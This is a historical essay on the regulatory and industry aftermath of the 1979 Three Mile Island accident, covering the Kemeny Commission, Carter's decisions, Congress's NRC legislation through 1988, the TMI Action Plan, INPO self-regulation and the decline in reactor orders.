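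The commissioners agreed with earlier investigators that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But they did not think "operator error" explained why trained people had turned it off. They blamed shallow training that had not prepared even senior operators for a confusing accident, and procedures that operators could read as telling them to turn the cooling off. Babcock & Wilcox's failure to act on Dunn's warning fitted the same pattern.

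The commission also criticised the whole approach to reactor safety. Regulators and engineers had studied the sudden break of a huge pipe in great detail, and had assumed that a plant that could survive this could survive a smaller break. Equipment must respond to a large break automatically because people would be too slow, but a small leak develops slowly and leaves much more to the operators. Small failures were also likely to happen much more often. Roger Mattson, who directed systems safety at the NRC, used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes when he testified about the agency's confidence in equipment and its neglect of the people running it.

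The commissioners thought that more rules would not solve this problem. The existing regulations were so complicated that companies and the NRC spent immense effort on compliance and came to mistake it for safety. The commissioners called for fundamental changes in the NRC's organisation, procedures and, "above all", attitudes. They called for the same changes in the industry, as far as the companies they had studied were typical. They had examined only one accident in depth and admitted that their evidence about the rest of the industry was limited.

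The report contained 44 recommendations, each approved by a majority of the members. The most dramatic was to abolish the five-member NRC and replace it with an executive agency under one administrator, preferably an outsider. Hendrie's helplessness on 30 March had shown the commissioners that one person needed to have authority over the staff and answer for the results. Congress had chosen a commission in 1946, partly because the powerful administrator proposed in the May-Johnson bill had frightened so many people.

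### The split over new reactors

The members could not agree on whether the NRC should stop issuing construction permits until the reforms were in place. According to Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, transcripts of their meetings showed that a majority generally favoured such a moratorium but disagreed about its conditions. The commission did not recommend any version of it. Kemeny thought a conditional halt would achieve little, because the regulators could announce that the industry had met the conditions.

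The supplemental views at the end of the report made the division public. Six members signed a joint statement, and Babbitt, Kemeny, Peterson, Pigford and Trunk wrote separately. At one extreme, Peterson thought fallible people running machines as complex as reactors would sooner or later cause a catastrophe. Pigford defended much of the industry's safety record and thought some of the commission's criticisms went beyond its evidence. Members with such different views found it much easier to agree that the NRC needed reform than on how long to stop building reactors.

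Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, accused the commissioners of avoiding clear answers. Their report had pleased almost everyone, including an industry relieved to escape a moratorium. Nader thought they had undercut their own warning that unchanged organisations with unchanged attitudes would not carry out fundamental reform. He also noted that they had proposed nothing to help citizens take part in the NRC's decisions or to protect whistleblowers. His complaint that they had evaded the larger question of replacing nuclear power is weaker, since Carter's instructions did not raise it. But a temporary halt to permits was well within their remit, and the report gave readers little idea how close they had come to recommending one.

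Two congressional subcommittees questioned Kemeny and seven other commission members on 31 October, the day after the commission reported. The transcript, U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), shows that some leading legislators were more willing than the commission to halt permits for new plants. Gary Hart, the Colorado Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee, asked why the commission had not recommended holding up permits, since it wanted new plants built far from cities and some of the proposed sites were not. Morris Udall, an Arizona Democrat and Hart's counterpart in the House, had opposed a moratorium before the accident but now leaned towards a conditional one.

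They were much less enthusiastic about the single administrator. Hart wanted to keep the range of opinion that several commissioners could provide. Jonathan Bingham, a New York Democrat, agreed with about 95 per cent of the report. But he thought the trouble lay mainly with the NRC's staff, most of whom had come from the AEC, and replacing the people at the top would not have changed that.

### Carter's response

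Carter replied on 7 December. He said he agreed fully with the commission's recommendations and would carry out "virtually all" of them, but he rejected the new agency and was cautious about several changes that needed legislation. The table summarises his main decisions, as listed in the fact sheet that Denton forwarded.

| Subject | What the commission recommended | What Carter decided |
|---|---|---|
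| NRC leadership | One administrator in the executive branch | Declined; kept the independent five-member commission but promised a plan to strengthen its chairman |
| Outside oversight | A permanent committee of up to 15 members, reporting to the president and Congress | Reduced to a five-member expert committee, reporting to the president and the public |
| NRC duties unrelated to safety | Review them for transfer to other agencies | Declined for the time being |
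| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | More staff, a legal right to intervene in hearings, and no duty to review every application | Agreed to strengthen it; left the legal changes for talks with Congress and the NRC |
| Licensing procedures | Settle safety issues early in the process | Supported the aim but withheld endorsement of the specific proposals |
| New permits and licences | Check each plant's safety, management and training, and approve the state's emergency plan first | Accepted that the NRC could do this case by case; endorsed its temporary pause, for six months at most |
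| Emergency planning outside plants | Give the lead to the Federal Emergency Management Agency | Accepted; set a deadline of June 1980 for reviewing plans in states with operating reactors |
| Operator training | Accredited training institutions, simulators and stricter requalification | Accepted; asked the NRC and the industry to act |

Carter kept the five commissioners because he valued their different views and their protection from political interference. He tried to fix the confusion about who was in charge while keeping the independence that Congress had wanted since 1946. He promised a new chairman from outside the agency, but meanwhile replaced Hendrie with John Ahearne, a sitting commissioner. Ahearne was still chairman when Carter left office in January 1981.

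Dependence on imported oil helps to explain why Carter would not accept a long halt. Iranian militants had seized the American embassy in Tehran a month earlier, and Carter cited events in Iran as proof that the country relied too heavily on foreign oil. He said one nuclear plant could replace 35,000 barrels a day. He still described nuclear power as an energy source of last resort, but said the country could not abandon it.

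Carter could not command the people who would do most of the practical work. The NRC was independent, so he could only ask it to strengthen inspections and put a resident inspector at every reactor. He told utilities to put a competent person in charge at each plant and at company headquarters, and to simplify and standardise control rooms. The two control rooms at Three Mile Island differed greatly, apparently because the utility had hired different engineering firms, although both reactors came from the same manufacturer. Carter also asked Congress for an extra $49.2 million for the NRC to speed up the reforms.

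### The other investigations

The Kemeny Commission was one of many groups that studied the accident. *The Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1980), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted at least twenty. Members of Congress had asked GAO for an independent inquiry, but it chose to monitor the others instead of conducting its own.

The NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, to direct its own inquiry. His group's report, released in January 1980, was no less critical than Kemeny's. It concluded that the main weaknesses in reactor safety were in management, including the NRC's own. Like Kemeny's report, it recommended a single administrator, a month after Carter had rejected the idea. It estimated that much of the fuel would have begun to melt within another thirty to sixty minutes if the supervisor had not closed the backup valve. The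 discovery that about half the core had melted anyway showed that even this estimate was too optimistic, though the containment had protected the public better than many people expected.

Later in 1980 the GAO compared eight of the investigations and found that the industry and the NRC had known about many of the faults before the accident. Dunn's memorandum was the clearest example. Even an excellent investigation could therefore find only so much that was new, because much of the problem was that people with the authority to act had not acted on what others already knew. The accident made Congress pay attention to those warnings, and the Senate put a limited ban on new construction into its NRC authorization bill before the Kemeny Commission reported.

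## What Congress passed and rejected after the accident, 1979 to 1988

When the reactor at Three Mile Island melted, Congress was already considering a bill to authorise the NRC's next budget. The agency had asked for $373.3 million for the fiscal year beginning in October 1979, and the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works had considered trimming the requested increase. After the accident, the committee approved the whole sum, moved some of it to more urgent work and added safety provisions. Members of both chambers then held much of their debate about reactors while considering this bill.

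The Senate passed its version of the NRC's fiscal 1980 authorization bill on 17 July 1979, before the Kemeny Commission or the NRC's own inquiry had reported. Gary Hart, who managed the bill, said it could deal only with the most immediate problems. The House passed a different version on 4 December, and the two chambers did not agree on a common text until June 1980. Carter signed it on 30 June, fifteen months after the accident and with three months left in the fiscal year it covered. The NRC's legal director, Howard Shapar, told colleagues in *Public Law 96-295, the NRC's FY 1980 Authorization Act* (1980) that the act was the first substantive change Congress had made to the agency's law since the accident.

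### The proposed halt to new reactors

In May 1979 the House Interior Committee voted 23 to 7 to stop the NRC from issuing construction permits for six months. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the halt, and Morris Udall, the committee's chairman, opposed it. According to *U. S. moves towards bar on N-plants*, a New Zealand newspaper report in the Papers Past archive, the measure would have held up six reactors in four states. The committee also approved a ban on starting up new reactors. Thomas O'Neill, the Speaker of the House, said he "would be very surprised" if the House did not agree.

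The Senate had already rejected a similar proposal from Hart and Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, for a six-month halt to NRC licensing starting in January 1980. According to *Nuclear Power*, a vote summary by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, they wanted to give the Kemeny Commission time to investigate and the administration time to act on the commission's findings before licensing resumed. Carter's administration opposed the halt.

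Markey tried again in the House on 29 November, a month after the Kemeny Commission reported. He argued that the NRC should issue no permits until the government had carried out all the Kemeny Commission's reforms. LCV's *Nuclear Construction Moratorium* shows that environmentalists considered this the most important nuclear vote of the year, but it also describes the amendment as partly symbolic. The NRC had already stopped issuing permits on its own, and the amendment would have affected at most six to eight plants, none already under construction. The House rejected it by almost two to one.

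Markey also had only weak support from the Kemeny Commission for his remedy. He could cite its criticism of the NRC, but its members had failed to agree on a moratorium. Had they recommended one, Carter and the House would have found it harder to reject. Because they did not, opponents could endorse the commission's report and vote against Markey without contradicting themselves.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Result |
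|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 1979 | Senate | Halt construction permits for six months from January 1980 | Rejected, 35 to 57 |
| 17 July 1979 | Senate | Pass the NRC authorization bill | Passed, 97 to 1 |
| 29 November 1979 | House | Halt construction permits for six months | Rejected, 135 to 254 |
| 10 June 1980 | House | Accept the conference committee's text | Passed, 386 to 9 |

Both votes on the bill itself were nearly unanimous, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. Legislators who disagreed about whether the country should build more reactors could agree on stricter rules for running them.

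### What Public Law 96-295 contained

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-295* (1980), only thirteen pages long, authorised $426.8 million, about $53 million more than the NRC had requested before the accident. Part of the money paid for 146 more resident inspectors, NRC employees who work at a particular plant instead of visiting from a regional office. The agency had begun the programme in 1977 with plans for 83 inspectors, and before the accident it had intended to add only 27 in 1980. Hart told the Senate that an inspector who knew a plant well could make quicker and better technical judgements. He also saw the change as a start to questioning the NRC's old assumption that utilities should bear the main responsibility for complying with its rules.

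Congress raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000 and removed the limit on total fines in any thirty-day period. Shapar gives this limit as $125,000, but the Senate committee's summary and a speech by its chairman, Jennings Randolph of West Virginia, both in the Congressional Record (1979), give $25,000. Under the old law, a company that committed ten violations in a month faced at most $50,000 in fines, whichever figure is correct. The new maximum was $1 million. Randolph said the NRC would have a credible means of enforcement for the first time.

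Several provisions dealt with the confusion of the accident's first days. Every reactor licence now had to require the operator to tell the NRC immediately about any accident that could release more radioactive material than the limits for normal operation allowed. The NRC could revoke the licence of a company that failed to do so. The Senate's first draft had used the term "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which came from the Price-Anderson insurance law. The conference committee replaced it with "accident" and explained that the word covered any unplanned event that made an excessive release more likely. The committee also wanted the NRC to write guidelines, before the requirement took effect, on what operators had to report.

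Congress told the NRC to set up direct telephone lines from every operating reactor to NRC headquarters and the nearest regional office. It also gave the agency ninety days to study ways of sending a reactor's main instrument readings to the government. A telephone line would have solved only part of the problem in 1979, because the operators themselves had misunderstood their instruments.

For that reason the provisions on operators mattered more. According to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, candidates for an operator's licence had needed only 70 per cent to pass the examination, and those who barely passed did not have to take further training. Congress left the new standard to the NRC, giving it six months to produce a plan with stricter criteria for training and for renewing and suspending licences. The NRC also had to consider compulsory simulator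 training and a new test for operators every six months, and to study whether plant managers should need licences. Shapar thought these instructions covered most of the investigators' major recommendations about operators, but the NRC could satisfy several of them by considering an idea and rejecting it.

Congress made it a crime for directors and employees of companies that built reactors or supplied their parts to knowingly break the rules and seriously weaken an important safety component. Offenders faced up to two years in prison and a fine of $25,000 a day. The offence did not cover people who ran reactors, although the accident had happened at a working plant. The conferees instead asked the head of the GAO to study whether it should, and to examine allegations about how the staff at Three Mile Island had tested for leaks before the accident.

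Some of the act had little to do with the accident. Dennis DeConcini, an Arizona Democrat, used the bill to respond to a case in Tucson, where a factory that made glowing watch faces had contaminated school food and a swimming pool with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Arizona regulated the factory under an agreement with the NRC, and state officials closed it more than two weeks after the NRC had suggested doing so. The NRC could not take over without giving notice and holding a hearing. The act let the NRC step in at once if a state failed to deal with an emergency.

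For several years the NRC had also been asking for the power to keep plants' detailed security arrangements secret. Congress granted it, but with far more conditions than it had attached to Restricted Data in 1946. The NRC had to show that disclosure could reasonably be expected to make theft or sabotage significantly more likely, use the minimum restrictions necessary, and report to Congress every three months on what it was withholding. Information about reactor security was therefore public unless the agency could justify secrecy, the reverse of the rule for Restricted Data.

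Much of the rest consisted of orders to plan and study. Congress asked for a national plan for reactor accidents, an outside review of the NRC's management, and a check of every operating reactor against the safety rules the NRC considered most important. Section 109 made new operating licences depend on emergency plans for the surrounding area. The conferees knew the NRC had already started many studies of its own, and told it to use them wherever possible instead of repeating the work.

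### What became of the population limits

In section 108, Congress told the NRC to set population limits for land around new reactors. Until then, a utility could build closer to a town if its plant had extra safety equipment. The conferees wanted to end this trade-off because the equipment could fail in an accident. The limits had to cover both the density and distribution of the population and apply regardless of the reactor's design. The NRC also had to consider whether people nearby could take shelter or evacuate. States could still impose stricter rules.

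Congress left two large gaps. It exempted anyone who had applied for a construction permit by 1 October 1979, which protected all the projects then in the pipeline. It also set no deadline, though the conferees said they wanted the NRC to finish most of the work by the end of September 1980. They added that the limits should not rule out reactors in any region, which made it hard to set a strict limit for the crowded north-east.

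The NRC invited comments on a new rule in July 1980. At the end of 1981 it put the work aside until it had better research on what a severe accident would release and had decided how safe reactors needed to be. It adopted a new siting rule only in 1996. The rule described areas of low population density as generally preferable but set no numerical limit, which the NRC left to its guidance for applicants. By then the delay had made little practical difference, because utilities had stopped ordering reactors and the detailed order from Congress had exempted the plants that companies still wanted.

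### A stronger chairman

Congress did not take up Kemeny's proposal for a single administrator. Carter had promised to strengthen the NRC's chairman, and he did so under a 1977 law that let a president reorganise an agency by sending Congress a plan. Such a plan took effect unless either chamber voted against it. Carter sent Reorganization Plan No. 1 in March 1980 and amended it in May. Neither chamber blocked it, and it took effect on 1 October.

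The five commissioners kept control of policy, rules and formal decisions in individual cases. The chairman became the agency's principal executive and spokesman, with authority over the staff through the executive director. The other commissioners still had to approve the most senior appointments. In an emergency at a particular plant, the chairman could use all the commission's powers alone and inform the others afterwards.

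Federal law generally requires commissions to meet in public, with notice, and the NRC had considered asking for an exception during accidents. *Task V.E*, the agency's review of legislation it might need after Three Mile Island, concluded that the plan made an exception unnecessary because the chairman could act without a meeting.

This was a reasonable response to the confused evacuation advice of 30 March 1979. But Kemeny's commission had also wanted one person to be responsible for the agency's routine work, where the chairman still shared power with four colleagues who could outvote him on any rule.

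### Later laws, 1983 to 1988

Congress's next NRC authorization act, for 1982 and 1983, made some kinds of licensing easier. Utilities complained that public hearings were keeping finished reactors idle, so legislators proposed to let the NRC issue temporary operating licences before the hearings ended. Markey tried to remove this provision in November 1981 and lost by 90 votes to 304, according to Voteview. His support had fallen with each attempt, though this vote was on a different question from his moratorium and voters had since elected a more conservative Congress.

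Kamerer (1982) reported in *Senate Consideration of S. 1207*, a memorandum to the commissioners, that the Senate also accepted amendments on quality assurance and on safety goals. The Senate approved the final text on 1 October 1982, and the bill became law in January 1983.

Its best-known provision, the Sholly amendment, grew out of the cleanup at Three Mile Island. In 1980 the NRC let Metropolitan Edison release radioactive krypton gas from the damaged reactor's building. Steven Sholly, who lived in the area, objected, and a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC had to hold any requested hearing before a licence change took effect. Congress reversed that rule for changes that involved no significant new hazard, allowing the NRC to approve them immediately and hold the hearing later. The agency's *Task V.E* describes the amendment as a way to protect the public quickly, but a utility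 could also use it for an ordinary change that it wanted for its own convenience.

Congress returned to operator training in the same month with the Nuclear Waste Policy Act. The Act dealt mainly with burying used reactor fuel, but one section gave the NRC a year to issue regulations or other guidance on training plant staff, including the use of simulators. In 1985 the NRC issued a policy statement rather than regulations, relying on the industry's own system for approving training programmes. A federal appeals court decided in 1990 that Congress wanted binding requirements, and the NRC adopted them in 1993. The agency took far longer than the legislators intended, as it had with the population limits, but this time Congress had set a deadline and a court could enforce the duty.

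In August 1988 Congress renewed the Price-Anderson Act for fifteen years and raised the money available after an accident from about $700 million to about $7 billion, almost all of it from the industry. After a serious accident at any plant, the owner of each reactor in the country might have to pay up to $63 million, at no more than $10 million a year. Utilities therefore had a direct financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. The government no longer had to contribute, but the law still limited what companies could owe. The new total was about the same as the property damage in the worst case Brookhaven estimated in 1957, but prices had roughly quadrupled since then.

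### Why Congress wrote no new founding law

The strongest reason is that the NRC could already do most of what reformers wanted. Its *Task V.E* considered six areas in which it might have needed new law. Two led to legislation, on hearings and on accident insurance, and Carter's reorganisation plan dealt with a third, emergency meetings. The NRC asked for nothing in the other three. It decided that its existing powers were enough for the cleanup and for a plant recovering from an accident, and it did not pursue a national company to run reactors for struggling utilities. An agency is a poor judge of whether Congress should replace it, and Kemeny's commission had found the NRC's attitudes a bigger problem than its powers. But the conferees agreed with the NRC in 1980, when they wrote that it would keep its existing authority unless they had expressly changed it. The low limit on fines did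 require a change in the law, which Congress made in one sentence.

Legislators also worried about energy shortages. Hart, who supported the moratorium, told the Senate that 70 licensed reactors supplied about 14 per cent of the country's electricity, and between 30 and 40 per cent in parts of the East and Midwest. Cuts in Iranian oil early in 1979 had shown how poorly the country was prepared for a fuel shortage, according to ProQuest's *96th Congress*, a summary of that Congress's work. In November, the month Markey lost, Congress authorised the president to draft a plan for rationing. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat, argued in July that the energy shortage was too serious for the government to close a reactor because state and federal officials disagreed about its emergency plan. He lost in the Senate, but the conference committee dropped the threat of closure. Other senators were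 working to create a board to speed up energy projects. Edmund Muskie of Maine complained in the Congressional Record in September that the Energy Committee had nearly let projects bypass existing laws.

Energy worries explain the defeat of the moratorium well, but they explain less convincingly why Congress kept the NRC. Congress could have replaced the regulator without closing any plants, as it did in 1974.

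The committee system made an ambitious law harder to write because nobody was responsible for a single law covering the whole subject. Since the end of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, two House committees and one Senate committee had overseen the NRC's budget, and the Senate's Energy Committee had its own interests in nuclear power. Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, told the Senate that nuclear waste was too large a subject for the authorization bill and belonged with the committees already studying it. Randolph introduced a separate waste bill the same day.

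Still, the division probably delayed the law more than it weakened it. There is little reason to think the old Joint Committee would have produced a bolder one. The Senate could also have created a special committee, as it did for McMahon in 1945. Instead, in June 1979 it gave the Environment Committee $401,700 for a one-year investigation, due to end the month Carter signed the act.

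## How the regulator and the industry changed, 1979 to the 1990s

In June 1980 Congress told the NRC to improve operator training, communications and emergency plans, but the agency had begun that work a year earlier under its existing powers. The utilities also started early, partly because they hoped policing themselves would keep the government from telling them how to manage their plants.

### The licensing pause

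After the accident, the NRC stopped issuing construction permits for new reactors and operating licences for finished ones. White House advisers worried about electricity supplies because, as Walker records, utilities expected to finish 38 plants by the end of 1982.

The NRC ended the pause in two steps. In February 1980 it again allowed companies to load fuel and run tests at low power. In August, after a halt of seventeen months, it issued its first full-power licence since the accident, to the second reactor at North Anna in Virginia. Most companies with nearly finished plants were eventually able to run them. According to a history published by the NRC, more than 40 other reactors received full-power licences over the next nine years.

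The NRC kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut much longer while it considered whether Metropolitan Edison was fit to run it. The agency had fined the company $155,000 for 148 violations, and the fine would have been $725,000 without a limit that Congress later removed. In 1981 the agency's inspectors reported that two shift supervisors had cheated in their licence examinations. The company later pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over false results from leak tests at the damaged reactor before the accident. Local opponents persuaded an appeals court that the NRC had to assess the psychological harm of a restart, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1983.

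In May 1985, after the parent company had replaced the executives most responsible, the commissioners voted four to one to let the reactor restart. It ran again that October, six and a half years after the accident. Mitchell Rogovin's inquiry had accused the NRC of having "virtually ignored" utility management before 1979. In this case the agency used its existing powers to keep a working reactor closed, largely because of the utility's managers.

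### The TMI Action Plan

Roger Mattson, who had testified about the agency's "mindset", led an NRC task force that recommended urgent changes in July 1979 and broader ones in October. The NRC gave operating plants until January 1980 to make the simplest changes and another year for those that needed new equipment. In May 1980 it issued the TMI Action Plan (NUREG-0660), which combined the advice from all the main investigations. The plan contained well over a hundred tasks, many of them studies for the NRC's own staff to carry out. In November a second document, NUREG-0737, set out the requirements the commissioners had approved for the plants, with a deadline for each.

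The table matches some of these requirements with the problems at Three Mile Island.

| Problem in 1979 | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A light showed the signal sent to the relief valve, not the valve's position | An indicator of whether the valve was actually open |
| Operators did not realise that water was boiling in the reactor | A meter showing how close the water was to boiling, and later other instruments to detect poor cooling of the core |
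| Nobody on the night shift could interpret an unfamiliar accident | An adviser with engineering training on every shift |
| Operators could pass their examination with 70 per cent | A pass mark of 80 per cent, and more practice on simulators |
| Important readings were scattered among hundreds of others | A review of each control room, and a console showing the main safety readings together |
| Hydrogen collected at the top of the reactor | Vents that operators could open from the control room |

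The new boiling meter continuously compared the water's temperature with its boiling point and displayed the margin. Water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. It boils at about 345°C at the normal pressure of a reactor like this one, but at about 290°C at half that pressure. In 1979 the operators had readings of both temperature and pressure, but they had to look up the boiling point themselves to see that the two readings together indicated steam.

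Changing the control rooms took longer. The NRC's *Control Room Design* describes the aim as giving operators better information to prevent or cope with accidents. In 1982, after the original deadlines for much of the plan had passed, the agency was still clarifying what it wanted from the new consoles.

An estimate in the NRC's files, made while the plan was still a draft, put the cost to the industry at $3.5 billion for equipment and construction and $32 billion for delays and longer shutdowns. The work would also take 13,000 person-years of technical labour. The cost per reactor ranged from $28 million to $700 million. The estimate was probably too high, because it assumed that the NRC would cut nothing more from the draft. About nine-tenths of the expected cost came from lost time. A utility with a working reactor could make many of the changes during refuelling shutdowns, but one with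 an unfinished reactor might have to redesign part of the plant while paying interest on what it had already built.

The NRC also tried to avoid missing another warning like the one from Davis-Besse in 1977. It created an office to collect and analyse reports of malfunctions from every plant, and assigned at least two resident inspectors to each site. The agency spent years arguing about whether it could express an acceptable level of risk in numbers.

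Critics thought the effort soon faded. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), counted 62 high-priority safety issues affecting many reactors since 1984, of which the NRC had closed 33 without requiring any change. The count does not show how many of those decisions were wrong, since a study can find that a suspected problem is minor. But POGO also quoted an NRC commissioner who in 1985 had accused the commission's majority of "open hostility" to the agency's regulatory mission, which is harder to explain as a technical disagreement.

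### The utilities police one another

Utility executives formed a committee within two weeks of the accident. They realised that another bad accident at any plant might close every plant. The committee created a centre to study the accident's technical causes, and then the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve how companies managed their plants. INPO began work in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million, funded by the utilities, and plans for a staff of 200. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

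Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) traces INPO to a recommendation by Carter's Kemeny Commission. INPO's leaders gave a different account when they briefed the NRC, saying they had seen the need for it in April and May 1979, months before the commission reported.

INPO sent small teams of experienced staff to compare each plant with the best practice elsewhere. The early visits showed that senior executives often did not know about safety problems at their own plants. INPO then rated each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and showed the ratings to all the chief executives at a private meeting each year. Walker quotes a scholar who called this method "management by embarrassment", because an executive whose plant had done badly had to face colleagues whose companies might pay for its mistakes.

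In *Hostages of Each Other*, the fullest study of INPO, Joseph Rees describes the organization as a surprising success for self-regulation. He calls its approach communitarian because its force came from the members' obligations to one another. This depended on unusual conditions. There were only a few dozen nuclear utilities, they seldom competed for the same customers, and the public judged them as a group. An executive therefore had far more to lose by ignoring a badly run company than by helping it.

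Fear that the public or the government would close the whole industry better explains why the utilities acted so quickly than money does. Devanney, a blogger scornful of the NRC, gives the financial explanation that the Price-Anderson Act had made the companies one another's insurers. But in 1979 an owner's share after an accident elsewhere was only about $5 million a reactor. It became a large sum only in 1988, when INPO was already eight years old.

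Insurance probably helped INPO keep its members. Utilities insured their plants against damage and long shutdowns largely through mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that insurance normally weakens a company's reasons to be careful, but that an insurer can still improve safety overall if it inspects its customers, attaches conditions and refuses bad risks. Accounts of INPO often add that a good rating reduced a plant's premiums, but the ratings were secret, so outsiders cannot easily check how much difference this made.

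The system depended on secrecy. Plant staff were more likely to admit mistakes to visitors who would not publish them, and executives could criticise one another without giving material to opponents of nuclear power. But people living near a plant could not see what the inspectors had found. Campaigners near the Nine Mile Point reactor in New York argued that INPO should publish its reports because it was doing the NRC's work. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily.

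Much of INPO's power came from the NRC. Walker notes that utility leaders wanted to reduce the "intrusion of government and prescriptive regulation into our management", and they could do so only if INPO made a visible difference. The clearest case came in 1987, after the NRC learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO successfully pressed the utility's board to replace its senior executives. INPO could go further than the NRC in saying who should run the company, but the NRC had already closed the plant when INPO approached the board.

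INPO also tried to limit the NRC's methods, objecting in a September 1989 letter to the agency's use of performance figures to compare plants and put pressure on utilities (INPO, 1989). INPO did both itself, in private. Its concern was reasonable, since managers who expect punishment for poor figures may learn to improve the figures without improving the plant. But its position would have left the most effective form of pressure entirely to the industry.

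Some legislators worried that the NRC was relying too heavily on INPO. In 1991 GAO examined whether the agency was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. The NRC had done something similar with training, relying on INPO's accreditation until the courts required binding rules. The two organisations have stayed close, and INPO wrote an entire part of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the agency published in 2026 for review by other governments.

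After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill in 2010, President Barack Obama's commission on the spill considered recommending a body like INPO for oil companies. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal. Oil companies compete with one another far more than utilities did in 1980, so INPO would be harder to copy there, whatever the regulator does.

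### Whether the plants became safer

Walker reports that American reactors produced 50 to 60 per cent of their possible output in the 1970s and about 70 per cent a decade later. This share, called the capacity factor, was close to 90 per cent by 2000. Across about a hundred reactors, the improvement since the 1970s added as much electricity as nearly forty new ones would have. Unplanned shutdowns fell from about 530 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007. Safety system failures and workers' radiation exposure also fell steadily from the mid-1980s.

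*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, argues that safety and reliable operation go together. They often do, because worn equipment and poorly trained operators cause both accidents and shutdowns. Credit for the improvements is much harder to assign, because the NRC's rules, INPO's visits and the companies' growing experience all had their effect during the same years, and no comparable group of plants went without any of them. Most of the improvements also came several years after the accident, when many of the newer reactors were past their early faults.

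Severe accidents are too rare to show directly whether these changes made reactors safer. The sociologist Charles Perrow predicted in 1984 that, without great luck, an accident would breach a reactor's containment within a decade. According to POGO, the NRC put the chance of another severe accident at about 50 per cent over twenty years. Neither accident happened in the United States, but a country could easily escape a 50 per cent risk without its reactors having become safer.

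In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where the ignored 1977 warning had originated, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to absorb neutrons, had leaked through a crack and eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. NRC staff had suspected such cracks and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced that decision.

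The NRC's published indicators for Davis-Besse had shown no serious problem, and the plant's capacity factor had been good, partly because an inspection had been postponed. The hole also exposed a type of risk that the 1980 reforms had largely not addressed, since better training and control rooms would not have stopped the acid. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Plants in the 21st Century* argues that the likely causes of a catastrophe change as reactors age, so inspectors have to change what they look for.

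### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

Utilities placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. These dates do not fit the simplest version of the claim, often made by supporters of nuclear power, that regulation after the accident ended reactor construction in the United States.

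The main trouble was that utilities had expected to sell far more electricity. For decades demand had grown by about 7 per cent a year, enough to double in the ten years or so it took to plan and build a large plant. After the oil crisis of 1973 growth fell to about 3 per cent, which raises demand by only a third in ten years. Utilities were clearly cutting back by 1974. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* says that in that year alone they cancelled plants with a capacity of nearly 130,000 megawatts. That equals about 130 large reactors, so the figure probably includes plants that companies only postponed.

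Reactors also suffered more than other power stations from high interest rates, because most of their cost comes before they sell any electricity. Banks' prime lending rate passed 20 per cent at the end of 1980. At 15 per cent, a company that had borrowed $1 billion for a nearly finished plant would pay $150 million in interest for each year of delay. Higher rates made each delay more expensive, and longer delays added more interest, so it is misleading to treat the two as separate causes.

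The new rules did most damage at half-built plants, where the NRC was asking for design changes when borrowing was very expensive. One industry representative feared that the agency's "big shopping list" would kill nuclear power. Walker counts 28 cancellations by early 1985, including some plants that were nearly complete, and attributes them to weak demand, high interest rates, cost overruns, delays, protests and bad construction. In February 1985 the business magazine *Forbes* called the nuclear programme "the largest managerial disaster in business history".

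An NRC list of abandoned projects gives some idea of how the causes differed. Companies gave up the Montague plant in Massachusetts, the New Haven plant in New York and the New England plant in Rhode Island in 1979 or 1980, before any had a construction permit. The simplest explanation is that the companies no longer needed the power. Marble Hill in Indiana and Midland in Michigan had permits and lasted until 1985 and 1986, by which time their owners had spent heavily. Rising costs, including the cost of meeting new requirements, were a much larger factor in those cases.

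*Nuclear Power in the USA*, published by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, attributes the long gap in reactor construction largely to cheaper gas and a history of delays. Gas helps explain the gap in the 1990s better than in the early 1980s, because a federal law restricted its use in new power stations from 1978 to 1987. In those years the usual alternatives to a reactor were a coal plant or no new plant.

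The accident also changed public opinion. Soon afterwards, one survey found for the first time that more Americans opposed building new reactors than supported it, though most did not want to close existing ones. An industry leader said that no utility executive would order a reactor "unless he wanted to be certified or committed".

In 1989 the NRC offered companies a single licence to build and run a reactor, but no utility applied for one until 2007. This suggests that licensing was not the main obstacle to new orders, and that even with a much simpler procedure, companies would not build plants they did not need or could not afford. It does not prove that regulation was cheap, because the safety requirements remained.

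## Emergency planning and the closure of the Shoreham plant, 1980 to 1994

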